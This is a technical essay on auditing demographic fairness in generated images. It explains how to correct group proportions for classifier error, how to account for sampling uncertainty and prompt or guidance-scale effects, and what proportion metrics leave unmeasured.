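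The confusion matrix has to match how the evaluator computes the proportions. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) distinguishes a hard confusion matrix, built from the classifier's final answers, from a soft one, built from its probabilities. An evaluator who averages probabilities needs the soft matrix, because the hard one would correct for the wrong errors. Each column of the soft matrix holds the average probabilities that the classifier gives to members of one group.

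### An estimator from epidemiology

Epidemiologists had the same problem long before anyone generated a face. A screening test misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones, so the share of positive results isn't the share of people with the disease. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction in the *American Journal of Epidemiology*:

true share = (positive share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

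Sensitivity is the test's accuracy on sick people, and specificity is its accuracy on healthy people. If group 0 takes the place of the sick, sensitivity becomes α₀, specificity becomes α₁, and the formula is the same as CLEAM's point estimate. Machine-learning researchers call it adjusted classify-and-count, a method associated with Forman. They usually write it as the measured share minus the false-positive rate, divided by the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had used a version of their estimator as early as 1966.

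The estimator was already decades old, though Teo and colleagues cite neither Rogan and Gladen nor Forman. Their lasting contribution is GenData and the evidence that classifier errors assumed to be negligible matter.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to language models that mark other models' answers correct or incorrect. It also shows where the raw measurement changes from too high to too low as the true proportion rises. For an image classifier, this happens at p*₀ = (1 − α₁) / (2 − α₀ − α₁). When CLIP classifies gender, this point is about 93% women, so CLIP overstated women's share for all four Stable Diffusion prompts. For ResNet-18 it is about 24%, so ResNet-18 understated women's share in the GAN faces.

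### Why CLEAM seemed to beat black-box shift estimation

Lipton and colleagues designed black-box shift estimation for classifiers applied to a changing population. One of their examples is a pneumonia detector, trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease, that suddenly flags 5% of patients. The method estimates the new rate of disease from the detector's outputs and its known error rates. It assumes label shift, meaning that the groups' proportions may change but members of each group look the same as before.

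The method first builds a matrix C, in which each entry is the share of all validation images with a given predicted group and a given true group. It then solves C·w = p̂, where p̂ contains the share of new images that the classifier assigns to each group. Each weight in w is a group's share of the new data divided by its share of the validation set, so multiplying the weights by the validation shares gives the group proportions in the new data.

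Each column of C is the corresponding column of A multiplied by that group's validation share. Those shares cancel in the final step, which leaves A⁻¹·p̂, the same estimate as CLEAM. With ResNet-18, a balanced validation set and a measured share of 0.610, the weights are 1.275 for women and 0.725 for men. Multiplying each weight by the group's validation share of 0.5 gives corrected proportions of 0.638 and 0.362.

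Yet Teo and colleagues report 0.621 for black-box shift estimation on these faces, an error of more than 3%, and similar shortfalls on StyleSwin. These errors seem to come from how they ran the comparison. They calculated the weights as Lipton and colleagues do, but then used them in place of the accuracies in CLEAM's algorithm. A weight is a ratio of two proportions and can exceed 1, so it isn't a valid accuracy. Substituting the weights directly would give 0.335, so they must have adapted them in some further way that they don't describe.

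They suggest that the method did worse because label shift is a strong assumption. But the estimator relies only on one consequence of that assumption, that the error rates stay the same, and so does CLEAM. If the rates had changed, both methods would have been wrong by the same amount. The comparison is not evidence that CLEAM is more accurate.

A related method that retrains the classifier with the weights made no useful difference to the raw count, which went from 0.610 to 0.609. Retraining changes a classifier's errors without removing them, so the new count also needs correcting.

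### Whether the accuracies carry over

Everything so far depends on the classifier making mistakes at the same rates on generated images as on the validation images. This was nearly true for the GAN faces. When Teo and colleagues replaced the classifier's accuracies on photographs with its accuracies on the generated faces, the average error for gender on StyleGAN2 fell only from 0.90% to 0.68%.

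Suppose the mismatch were larger and ResNet-18 correctly classified only 90% of the generated women, perhaps because the generator gave many of them short hair. It would measure a true share of 0.642 as 0.584. Correcting with the accuracy from photographs, 94.7%, would give 0.610, still more than three percentage points too low. CLEAM's interval, about ±0.009, would not account for this error.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased when the validation and test sets contain different proportions of each group, provided that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true label. A balanced set of photographs can therefore be used to correct the results for an unbalanced generator, as long as the classifier recognises women in the photographs as reliably as it recognises generated women.

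Reusing one set of error rates for several models is riskier. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) gives an example in which Mistral Large graded two other language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw grades showed it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with shared error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38).

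Gender classifiers for portraits can reach a J above 0.9, so an error that large is unlikely. It is more likely with race and age, particularly if one generator produces sharp studio portraits and another produces small faces in crowds.

### Uncertainty in the accuracies

CLEAM treats α₀ and α₁ as exact, which Teo and colleagues justify by assuming a large validation set. With a few hundred labelled images per group, the accuracies have their own margins of error, and the interval should include them. Lee and colleagues use a variance formula that does so, drawing on work by Lang and Reiczigel. In the notation used here, it is

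Var = [ p̂₀(1 − p̂₀)/n + p₀²·α₀(1 − α₀)/m₀ + (1 − p₀)²·α₁(1 − α₁)/m₁ ] / (α₀ + α₁ − 1)²

where p₀ is the corrected proportion, n is the number of generated images, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of validation images from each group. CLEAM's interval reflects only the term with n.

The table gives the resulting 95% margins for 12,000 generated images, 500 validation images per group and a corrected proportion of 0.638. The last classifier is hypothetical.

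| Classifier (α₀, α₁) | J | Accuracies treated as exact | Accuracies treated as estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (0.947, 0.983) | 0.930 | ±0.009 | ±0.017 |
| VGG-16 (0.801, 0.919) | 0.720 | ±0.012 | ±0.035 |
| Weak classifier (0.60, 0.55) | 0.150 | ±0.06 | ±0.22 |

For ResNet-18, nearly two thirds of the variance comes from uncertainty about its accuracy on women. Generating more images hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would leave a margin of ±0.014. A larger validation set, with 5,000 images per group, would reduce the margin to ±0.010.

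Lee and colleagues also propose collecting more validation labels for whichever group adds more uncertainty. Here, the best division of 1,000 images would be about 750 of women and 250 of men, but it would narrow the margin only from ±0.017 to ±0.016, so an equal split is good enough.

Teo and colleagues' results suggest that their intervals are too narrow. They published 16 intervals for the GANs, one for each combination of two generators, two attributes and four networks, and averaged each over five runs. Five of the 16 exclude the share the human judges found, whereas true 95% intervals would miss it about one time in 20. The misses aren't independent, because the same classifiers were used for more than one interval. Differences between photographs and generated faces may also have caused some of the misses.

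Simulation can also give a 95% interval for the corrected share, in place of the formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to classify 65,704 pairs taken from different reviewers of scientific papers as similar or not. On labelled pairs, the model had correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers resampled the papers, drew new values for the two accuracies from binomial distributions and recalculated the corrected share. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. An image audit could use the same method, resampling prompts instead of papers.

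### When the correction fails

As α₀ + α₁ approaches 1, J approaches 0 and the measured proportion depends less on the true one. The correction then magnifies errors in the measured proportion, and the variance of the corrected proportion grows as 1/J². At J = 0.15, an error of one percentage point in the measured proportion becomes nearly seven points in the corrected one. At J = 0, the formula divides by zero, and no other correction would work because the classifier measures the same proportion for every generator.

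The formula also gives an impossible, negative share when the measured share is below 1 − α₁. For example, ResNet-18 mislabels 1.7% of men as women, so a measured share of 1% women gives a corrected share of (0.010 − 0.017) / 0.930 = −0.008. Either the classifier happened to make fewer mistakes than expected on this batch, or its true error rate on the generated images is lower than 1.7%.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrects for the errors of a language model that checked whether recommended titles were in a catalogue. For the MovieLens film catalogue, the researchers had only three labelled titles from outside the catalogue to estimate the model's specificity. Three of the four corrected rates fell below zero, and the researchers judged the correction unusable for MovieLens.

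Evaluators commonly clip estimates, replacing negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* set estimates to 0 when the measured share was below 0.032, a threshold based on only three mistakes in 94 pairs. In a group-proportion audit, readers could easily mistake a clipped 0 for proof that the generator never depicts the group. The evaluator should report that the estimate was clipped and give the upper end of the interval.

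This problem is most likely with rare groups. Suppose 1% of a generator's faces are Black, and a classifier correctly labels 95% of them but also labels 3% of all other faces as Black. The measured share will be 3.9%, nearly four times the true share. The correction brings the estimate back to 1%, but with 500 validation images per group the margin of error is about ±1.7 percentage points, so the evaluator can't tell whether the generator underrepresents Black people or omits them entirely.

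Correction can make a good measurement slightly worse. According to Fiedler, Greiner showed in 2003 that the Rogan–Gladen estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw share when the bias is small and the correction mostly adds noise. In simulations by Teo and colleagues, a classifier with almost equal accuracies on the two genders gave a share of 0.501 for a balanced generator, and CLEAM changed it to 0.502, slightly further from the true value of 0.5. The loss is trivial, but it would grow with a weaker classifier or a smaller validation set.

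### Labelling a random subset instead

An evaluator can avoid error rates altogether by hand-labelling a random sample of the generator's own images. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses such a sample to estimate the classifier's net error and subtracts that from the full count:

estimate = classifier's share among all images − (classifier's share in the labelled sample − human share in the labelled sample)

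Suppose ResNet-18 labels 61.0% of 12,000 images as women. People then label another 1,000 random images from the same generator and find 640 women, while the classifier labels 612 of the same images as women. It undercounts women by 28 in 1,000, so the corrected estimate is 0.610 + 0.028 = 0.638.

False positives and false negatives offset each other, so only the difference between them shifts the measured proportion. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but these 24 errors shifted the measured rate by only 0.040. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects this shift without assuming anything about which items the judge is likely to misclassify. It can be applied to any number of groups, one at a time, without inverting a matrix.

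PPI++ refines PPI by adjusting how much the classifier contributes to the estimate. It starts from the group's share of the labelled sample according to the human labels, then adds λ times the difference between the share the classifier assigns to the group among all images and the share it assigns in the sample. Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 ignores the classifier. The evaluator chooses the λ that gives the estimate the smallest variance.

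Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples when both use the same randomly chosen labels. The table applies their formulas to a generator whose output is 63.8% women, with 1,000 labelled images and 12,000 unlabelled ones.

| Method | 95% margin with ResNet-18 | 95% margin with VGG-16 |
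|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.030 | ±0.030 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±0.016 | ±0.033 |
| PPI | ±0.015 | ±0.025 |
| PPI++ | ±0.014 | ±0.022 |

With ResNet-18, the corrections perform about equally well, and each halves the margin of error obtained from human labels alone. With VGG-16, the weaker network, Rogan–Gladen does slightly worse than using the human labels alone and ignoring the classifier and its 12,000 extra images. PPI++ still improves somewhat on the human labels alone with VGG-16, and its estimate approaches the human-label estimate as J falls towards 0.

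PPI's drawback is that each generator needs its own labels. Lee and colleagues show that PPI becomes biased if the labelled sample and the test data have different distributions, and they prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason. Fiedler shows that when labels from one model are reused for another, PPI++ can stay unbiased only with λ = 1/J, which turns it into the Rogan–Gladen estimator, with the same instability.

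For an audit of generated images, this drawback mostly means more labelling work. The evaluator can always draw a new random sample from the generator being audited, and can use the same labels to validate the classifier and correct the proportions. PPI++ is the better choice whenever people can label several hundred images per generator. Rogan–Gladen is useful when they can't, or when an evaluator wants to correct published proportions and has only the classifier's confusion matrix. In an audit with 150 prompts, one labelled random sample across all the prompts is enough to correct the overall proportions, but correcting each prompt separately with PPI would take 150 labelled samples.

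## How many samples to draw, and when two models differ

Even with a perfect classifier, two batches of images from the same generator will contain slightly different shares of women. An evaluator needs to know how large these differences usually are before interpreting a gap between a generator and its target, or between two generators.

### Chance error in a proportion and in FD

The standard error of a proportion measures how far the share in a random sample typically lies from the generator's share. For a generator's share p and n independent images, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95% of sample shares fall within 1.96 standard errors of p. When the classifier used by Choi and colleagues labelled 52 of 100 sample faces female, the standard error was five percentage points, so the generator's share could have been anywhere from about 42% to 62%.

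Sampling error doesn't bias a measured proportion, but it raises the average FD of a balanced generator above zero, because a distance can't be negative. Suppose a generator is perfectly balanced and the classifier never makes a mistake. A sample of 400 images will contain exactly 200 women only about 4% of the time, and every other result gives an FD above 0. For two groups with equal targets, the average FD is about 1/√(πn) for n images, which is 0.028 for 400 images and 0.006 for 10,000.

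| Images | Standard error of a 50% share | 95% margin | Average FD of a fair generator, 2 groups | Average FD of a fair generator, 7 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | ±9.8 points | 0.056 | 0.089 |
| 400 | 2.5 points | ±4.9 points | 0.028 | 0.044 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | ±3.1 points | 0.018 | 0.028 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | ±1.0 points | 0.006 | 0.009 |

The bias disappears as the true imbalance grows. With 400 images, a generator with 52% women has a true FD of 0.028 and an average measured FD of 0.037. At 55% women, both are 0.071. The bias therefore matters most for generators that researchers have successfully balanced. If the target proportions are also estimated from a sample, their sampling error adds to the generator's. With 10,000 images from a fair generator, estimating the target from 10,000 reference images would raise the average FD from 0.006 to 0.008.

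An evaluator can remove the bias from the squared FD by subtracting Σ p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1), summed over the groups. If 15 of 25 images show women, the raw FD is 0.141 and its square is 0.02. The correction is also 0.02, so the result is 0, and the sample shows no more imbalance than chance would produce on average. The result is sometimes negative. When averaging over many prompts, the evaluator should keep negative values, because replacing them with 0 would bring the bias back.

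### Averaging over batches

Suppose an evaluator draws two batches of 400 images from a generator and finds 210 women in the first and 190 in the second. Each batch has an FD of 0.035, so the average FD is also 0.035. The pooled sample has 400 women in 800 images and an FD of 0, because the two deviations cancel. They don't cancel in the average because FD is never negative.

With 30 batches of 400, the average of the 30 FDs for a balanced generator would still be about 0.028, and adding more batches would not correct this error. The FD of the pooled 12,000 images would average 0.005. Teo and colleagues average the proportions first, which gives the same result as pooling. They also tried batch sizes from 100 to 600 and recommended 400, because smaller batches gave slightly larger errors and bigger ones helped little. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the total number of images, though,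 so 12 batches of 1,000 would do just as well.

Papers don't always make clear which average they report. In their side experiment with coloured shapes, Choi and colleagues report an average FD of 0.002 after reweighting. If they had averaged FDs over sets of 10,000 samples, the size they used for faces, even a balanced generator would have scored about 0.006. A balanced generator needs about 80,000 images to reach an average of 0.002, so they may have used larger samples or pooled the counts.

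### A gain of 0.002

*Fair Generative Models via Transfer Learning* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) introduced fairTL, which uses a small balanced dataset to adapt a generator trained on a biased one. The paper claimed state-of-the-art fairness. In one comparison, with a training set that was 90% women and a reference set a tenth of its size, fairTL had an FD of 0.105, compared with 0.107 for Choi and colleagues' importance weighting.

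Dividing these scores by √2 and adding 0.5 converts them back into shares of the larger group, 57.4% and 57.6%. The gain is 0.14 percentage points. At these shares, one set of 10,000 samples has a standard error of 0.5 points, and the difference between two such sets has a standard error of 0.7 points, five times the gain. Even with ten sets of 10,000 for each generator, the 95% margin for the difference would be ±0.4 points. An evaluator would need about 1.9 million images from each generator to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain this small.

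These figures account only for variation in which images are sampled. Two runs of the same training method can also produce generators with different proportions, so comparing methods requires training several generators with each. Choi and colleagues calculate their standard errors by repeatedly sampling their trained models, so those errors don't include variation between training runs.

### Whether classifier error cancels in a comparison

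In their later paper on measurement, Teo and colleagues gave a different reason to doubt such gains. They expressed fairTL's gain as a relative change of 0.32% in the measured share, and another method's gain over importance weighting as 0.75%. Among the four networks they had trained, the smallest relative error on GAN faces was 4.98%, so they argued that the gains fell inside the range of classifier error. (CLIP did better on the same faces, with errors below 2%, but these were still larger than the gains.)

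But classifier errors affect the difference between two measured shares differently from how they affect each share. If the classifier has the same accuracies on both generators, the measured difference is J times the true one, just as it is for a generator and a reference set. Such a classifier with J = 0.93 makes a true difference look 7% smaller, but it can't create or reverse one.

Teo and colleagues' results provide a test. The table gives women's share of the faces from their two GANs, as measured by the human judges and by each of five classifiers.

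| Labels from | StyleGAN2 | StyleSwin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 64.2% | 65.6% | 1.4 points |
| ResNet-18 | 61.0% | 62.0% | 1.0 |
| ResNet-34 | 59.6% | 61.0% | 1.4 |
| MobileNetV2 | 60.7% | 62.3% | 1.6 |
| VGG-16 | 53.2% | 55.5% | 2.3 |
| CLIP | 65.3% | 66.6% | 1.3 |

VGG-16's estimates were 10 to 11 points too low for each generator, but its estimate of the difference between them was off by only 0.9 points. All five classifiers correctly found more women among the StyleSwin faces. Judging a gain against the error in a single model's share is therefore much too strict.

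The cancellation isn't complete, because a classifier's accuracy can differ between generators. ResNet-18, for example, was slightly better at recognising women and slightly worse at recognising men in StyleSwin's faces than in StyleGAN2's. If both generators had been perfectly balanced, its published accuracies would have given measured shares of 47.8% for StyleGAN2 and 49.6% for StyleSwin, and FDs of 0.031 and 0.006. That is a difference of 1.75 points where none exists, over ten times fairTL's gain. (The StyleSwin accuracies don't quite reproduce the share that ResNet-18 actually measured, so this is only a rough guide to the size of the problem.)

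Teo and colleagues were therefore right to distrust a gain of 0.14 points, although the 4.98% figure doesn't show that they were. Sampling error alone makes the result uninformative, and a small change in the classifier's accuracy could produce or hide a gain of that size.

FD adds another difficulty. If a classifier's accuracies are unequal, the measured FD is zero at a share other than the target. The measured shares will still be in the right order, but the FDs may not be. With VGG-16, a generator with 58% women gets a lower FD than a balanced one. The ranking by FD is safe if both generators' shares are on the same side of the target and on the same side of this false zero. The classifier that Teo and colleagues used in their own comparison of BigGANs has its false zero at 50.2% women, so an FD ranking of generators with 57% or more is safe as long as the accuracies are the same for both.

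### Importance weighting measured again

In that comparison, Teo and colleagues tested whether importance weighting works. They used the original code to train two BigGANs on CelebA, one with the weighting and one without, and corrected the measured shares with CLEAM. They did this for gender and again for black hair. The table gives the share of the larger group.

| Attribute | Estimate | Without weighting | With weighting | Difference |
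|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Measured | 0.727 | 0.680 | 0.047 |
| Gender | Corrected | 0.738 | 0.690 | 0.048 |
| Black hair | Measured | 0.729 | 0.716 | 0.013 |
| Black hair | Corrected | 0.803 | 0.785 | 0.018 |

The correction raises the estimated imbalance in hair colour from about 73/27 to 80/20, but it changes the effect of the weighting much less. For gender, weighting reduces FD by 21% before the correction and 20% after it. For black hair, it reduces FD by about 6% either way.

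The corrected 95% intervals for the weighted and unweighted generators don't overlap, which Teo and colleagues take as statistical support for the method. This rules out sampling error as an explanation for the difference, but it adds no evidence about classifier error. They corrected both generators with the same accuracies, so the correction subtracts the same constant from both shares and divides both by J. That stretches the difference and the intervals equally, so the uncorrected intervals didn't overlap either. Checking whether the classifier was equally accurate on both BigGANs would require human labels for images from each.

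Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is also too strict as a general test. If two shares each have a standard error of 0.5 points, their 95% intervals overlap until the shares differ by about 2 points, but a difference of 1.4 points is significant at the 5% level. An evaluator should calculate an interval for the difference between the shares.

### How much the prompt matters

The errors discussed so far are small compared with the effect of changing a few words in the prompt. Teo and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion four prompts that mean nearly the same thing and differ only in their last words.

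| Ending of the prompt | True share of women | FD from equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| "an individual" | 0.186 | 0.444 |
| "one person" | 0.226 | 0.387 |
| "a human being" | 0.262 | 0.337 |
| "a person" | 0.548 | 0.068 |

Changing "one person" to "a person" in the prompt raises women's share by 32 points. Sampling error is too small to explain this, since with 500 images per prompt the 95% margin of error for each share would be about ±4 points. Classifier error can't explain it either, because the shares come from human labels. Teo and colleagues also generated images from two prompts with the same random seeds, which fix the starting noise. In some pairs, the pose stayed the same while the apparent gender changed.

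Because the share varies so much between prompts, generating more images from the same few prompts soon stops helping. The four shares average 0.306, with a standard deviation of 0.165. If these prompts are typical of the neutral prompts an evaluator cares about, the standard error of the average share over m prompts with k images each is roughly √(0.165²/m + 0.19/(mk)). The table shows three ways to divide 1,000 images among prompts.

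| Prompts | Images per prompt | Standard error of the average share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 250 | 8.3 points |
| 40 | 25 | 2.9 points |
| 100 | 10 | 2.2 points |

The value of 0.165 is a rough estimate, since it comes from only four prompts. But with four prompts, even an unlimited number of images would leave an error of about eight points. This error doesn't arise if the evaluator only wants to know about those four prompts.

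### How much the guidance scale matters

Text-to-image diffusion models have a setting called the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt shapes the image. At each denoising step, the model predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. It combines the predictions as follows, where w is the guidance scale:

guided prediction = empty-prompt prediction + w × (prompted prediction − empty-prompt prediction)

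At w = 0, the prompt has no effect. At w = 1, the model uses the prompted prediction as it is, and higher values exaggerate the prompt's effect. Users raise the scale to get images that fit the prompt better, but the images then vary less.

In an idealised account, guidance multiplies each image's probability by its fit to the prompt raised to the power w, the guidance scale. Suppose a model draws women and men equally often without a prompt, and images of men fit the prompt "a lawyer" twice as well as images of women. The ratio of men to women is 2 to 1 at w = 1 but 8 to 1 at w = 3, so men's share rises from 67% to 89% with the same model and prompt.

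Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, using prompts for 33 occupations at five guidance scales. They used CLIP to classify gender in 100 images for each occupation and scale, and repeated the experiment with three seeds. For FLUX.2, an occupation's highest and lowest shares of women across the five scales differed by an average of 15.9 percentage points. Raising the scale strengthened the majority gender in 96.2% of combinations of occupation and prompt wording where men are the real-world majority, but in only 39.6% of those where women are, so averaging over occupations doesn't cancel the effect.

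A generator balanced at one guidance scale can still be unbalanced at others. Kim and colleagues tested a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had been fine-tuned for balance at its default scale of 7.5. Its share of women still varied by an average of 19.3 points between scales of 2.5 and 12.5. Their method, StayFair, adjusts the empty prompt for each occupation to make the guidance more neutral, and it reduced this range to 9.4 points. For FLUX.2, it reduced the range from 15.9 to 8.4 points.

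These ranges have the same upward bias as FD, since the highest share minus the lowest can't be negative. Suppose 86% of a generator's images show men at every scale. With 100 independent images at each of five scales, chance alone would produce an average range of about 8 points. StayFair's remaining 8.4 points could therefore be mostly due to chance, and StayFair could have reduced true drift by more than the published figures suggest. Chance would contribute less if the researchers reused the same starting noise at every scale.

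### An audit across guidance scales

Testing every guidance scale multiplies the number of images needed. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal test and a more efficient way to run it.

For one prompt and a list of K scales chosen in advance, the auditor generates an image from each of N seeds at every scale. CLIP gives each image a masculine score from 0 to 1. The gap at one scale is the distance between the average score and 0.5, and the audit uses the largest gap over all the scales. The interval around it is plus or minus

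ε = √( log(2K/α) / (2N) )

This formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any scores between 0 and 1, and it accounts for the auditor checking K scales. With probability at least 1 − α, the interval contains the true largest gap. The audit supports the claim of fairness if the whole interval is within a stated tolerance, finds a violation if the whole interval is above it, and is inconclusive otherwise.

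Rahman and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict how the masculine score changes during generation, so that they could avoid generating every image in full. For training data, they ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 1,000 seeds at each of six guidance scales, decoded the unfinished image at each of the 50 denoising steps and scored it with CLIP. The transformer predicts the next score from up to 25 earlier ones and the guidance scale. It produces a final score in 0.259 seconds, 19.4 times as fast as the 5.035 seconds needed when the image is actually generated.

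They tested the imitation on three prompts at eight scales that it had not seen in training. In 18 of the 24 cases, its distribution of final scores was no further from the real one than a random resample of the real scores would typically be. They then used 1,000 simulated scores per prompt and scale to audit Stable Diffusion 1.5 with and without StayFair, with a tolerance of 0.10 and α = 0.10.

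| Prompt | Largest gap, standard model | Largest gap, with StayFair | Verdict for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0.367 to 0.468 | 0.162 to 0.263 | Violation |
| Librarian | 0.405 to 0.506 | 0.338 to 0.439 | Violation |
| Scientist | 0.068 to 0.168 | 0.041 to 0.142 | Inconclusive |

The intervals account for the limited number of simulated scores but not for errors in the imitation. For the scientist prompt, the Wasserstein distance between simulated and real scores was as high as 0.093. The difference between two averages can be as large as the Wasserstein distance, so the error could be nearly as large as the 0.10 tolerance. Running more simulations would narrow the interval without reducing this error. The violations for the standard model are much less likely to be due to this error, because the gaps are far above 0.10 and the distances for those two prompts never exceeded 0.070.

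The saving is also smaller than 19.4 times for a single audit. Each prompt needs its own imitation, which requires 6,000 full generations (1,000 seeds at each of six scales), while auditing eight scales directly with 1,000 seeds each takes 8,000. The imitation is worthwhile when an auditor wants to test many more scales for the same prompt, or when the developer supplies the recorded trajectories.

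The average CLIP score isn't a group proportion either. If every image had a masculine score of 0.6, the gap would be only 0.1, although a classifier that assigns hard labels would label every person a man. An evaluator can still use the rest of the design, including the list of scales set in advance and the three possible verdicts, with real images and ordinary counts.

### A sampling plan

The number of images depends on the smallest difference that would matter. For two generators near 50%, with independent samples, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the 5% level requires about these numbers:

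| True difference | Images from each generator |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 2 points | 9,800 |
| 1 point | 39,000 |

These sample sizes assume a perfect classifier and a single prompt. An imperfect classifier shrinks the measured difference, so the evaluator should divide the sample sizes by J². With VGG-16's accuracies on gender, this nearly doubles the required sample.

The evaluator can then proceed as follows:

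1. **Prompts.** Write down the kind of request the audit covers and collect at least several dozen prompts for it, including different wordings of the same request. Give both generators the same prompts, so that differences between prompts mostly cancel in the comparison.
2. **Seeds.** Use new seeds for each prompt. When comparing two settings of one generator, or a generator before and after fine-tuning, use the same seeds for both and count how many images change group. Suppose that among 1,000 seeds, 70 images change from a woman to a man and 30 change the other way. Women's share falls by four points, with a standard error of 1.0 point. Independent samples with shares of 60% and 56% would have a standard error of 2.2 points.
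3. **Settings.** Test the default guidance scale and the lowest and highest that users are likely to choose. Report each result separately as well as the worst one, and keep other settings, such as the number of denoising steps, fixed.
4. **Classifier.** Have people label a random sample of images from each generator, because a difference in the classifier's accuracy can look like a difference in fairness.
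5. **Selection.** If developers choose the best of several versions by its score, draw a fresh sample for the published result. Among ten generators that all have 55% women, the lowest share measured on 400 images each would typically be about 51%.
6. **Analysis.** Calculate the difference between the generators for each prompt and average it. Resample whole prompts to get the interval, keeping both generators' results for a prompt together.

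For example, 40 prompts, 25 seeds and three guidance scales make 3,000 images per generator. Stable Diffusion 1.5 would take a little over four hours to generate them at Rahman and colleagues' speed of about five seconds per image.

Twenty-five images per prompt are enough to average a group's share over the prompts, but too few to average raw FDs. Even if the model were perfectly balanced on every prompt, sampling noise would make the average FD about 0.11. To keep opposite stereotypes from cancelling out, an evaluator should therefore average the bias-corrected squared FDs over the prompts or generate several hundred images per prompt.

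## What correct proportions leave unmeasured

Suppose an evaluator draws a large sample, has people check the classifier on the generator's own images, and finds that the corrected proportions match the target exactly. The evaluator still doesn't know what the people in each group look like or how well the generator draws them.

### Splitting the distance in two

KL divergence can compare whole distributions of images as well as group proportions. Let p_ref(x) be the probability of image x in the reference distribution and p_θ(x) its probability under the generator. If each image belongs to exactly one group u, the divergence splits into two parts:

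1. The probability of an image is the probability of its group times the probability of the image within that group, so p_ref(x) = p_ref(u) · p_ref(x|u), and likewise for p_θ.
2. Dividing one by the other and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum: log(p_ref(x)/p_θ(x)) = log(p_ref(u)/p_θ(u)) + log(p_ref(x|u)/p_θ(x|u)).
3. Averaging over reference images gives

KL(p_ref ‖ p_θ) = Σ p_ref(u) · log(p_ref(u)/p_θ(u)) + Σ p_ref(u) · KL(p_ref(x|u) ‖ p_θ(x|u))

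Both sums run over the groups. The first depends only on the group proportions. The second is the average divergence within groups, weighted by each group's share of the reference. Neither sum can be negative, so neither can offset the other.

FD depends only on p_ref(u) and p_θ(u), so the second sum doesn't affect it. A true FD above zero therefore means that the generator differs from the reference, but the two can also differ when the true FD is zero.

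Suppose a reference has equal shares of women and men, and half of each gender is young and half older. Suppose also that the generators below draw each combination of gender and age perfectly and get only the shares of these combinations wrong.

| Generator | Group term | Within-group term | Total KL | FD for gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% women, ages balanced | 0.511 | 0 | 0.511 | 0.566 |
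| 50% women, 90% of each gender young | 0 | 0.511 | 0.511 | 0 |
| 50% women, 90% of the women young, men's ages balanced | 0 | 0.255 | 0.255 | 0 |

The first two generators have the same KL divergence from the reference, but one's FD is 80% of the way to the worst possible score and the other's is perfect.

An evaluator who also counts age will detect the problem with the second generator, whose FD over the four combinations is 0.4. Each added attribute moves part of the within-group term into the group term. But the evaluator has to think of the attribute first, and lists of sensitive attributes don't include some differences, such as blurred faces or the same smile in every image.

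If the target is a list of percentages, such as equal shares or labour statistics, the second sum is undefined. Official figures can show that 7% of pilots are women, but they don't include the distribution of those women's appearances. Measuring the within-group part therefore requires a collection of real images.

### A perfect score with two faces

In the extreme case, a generator memorises one woman's face and one man's face and produces each half the time. Its proportions are 50/50, so its true FD is 0. If the reference contains 1,000 equally common faces of each gender, the total variation distance between generator and reference is 0.999, where 1 means no overlap. The KL divergence is infinite, because the generator never produces the other 1,998 faces.

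The measured FD would probably be 0 as well. If ResNet-18 were as accurate as it is on photographs, it would classify a random woman's face and a random man's face both correctly about 93% of the time. If it got just one of them wrong, every image would have the same label, and the measured FD would be 0.707.

A developer is unlikely to release this generator, but milder versions of it are common. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) observe in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* that repeated samples for one prompt often cover only a few visually distinct kinds of picture.

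Low variety can also make the correction for classifier errors inaccurate. Suppose a generator draws women with only 20 distinct faces. ResNet-18 would classify about 94.7% of them correctly on average, but each face it got wrong would lower its accuracy by five points. Across different sets of 20 faces, its accuracy would have a standard deviation of about five points. Drawing more images from the generator wouldn't reduce this uncertainty, because they would show the same 20 women. Error rates measured on varied photographs could therefore be far from the classifier's error rates on this generator's images. Estimating the error rates from a labelled random sample of the generator's own output avoids the problem.

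### Images that nobody can recognise

Most attribute classifiers have no "not a face" category, so they label even a smear of pixels as a woman or a man. CLIP does the same with a picture of a chair.

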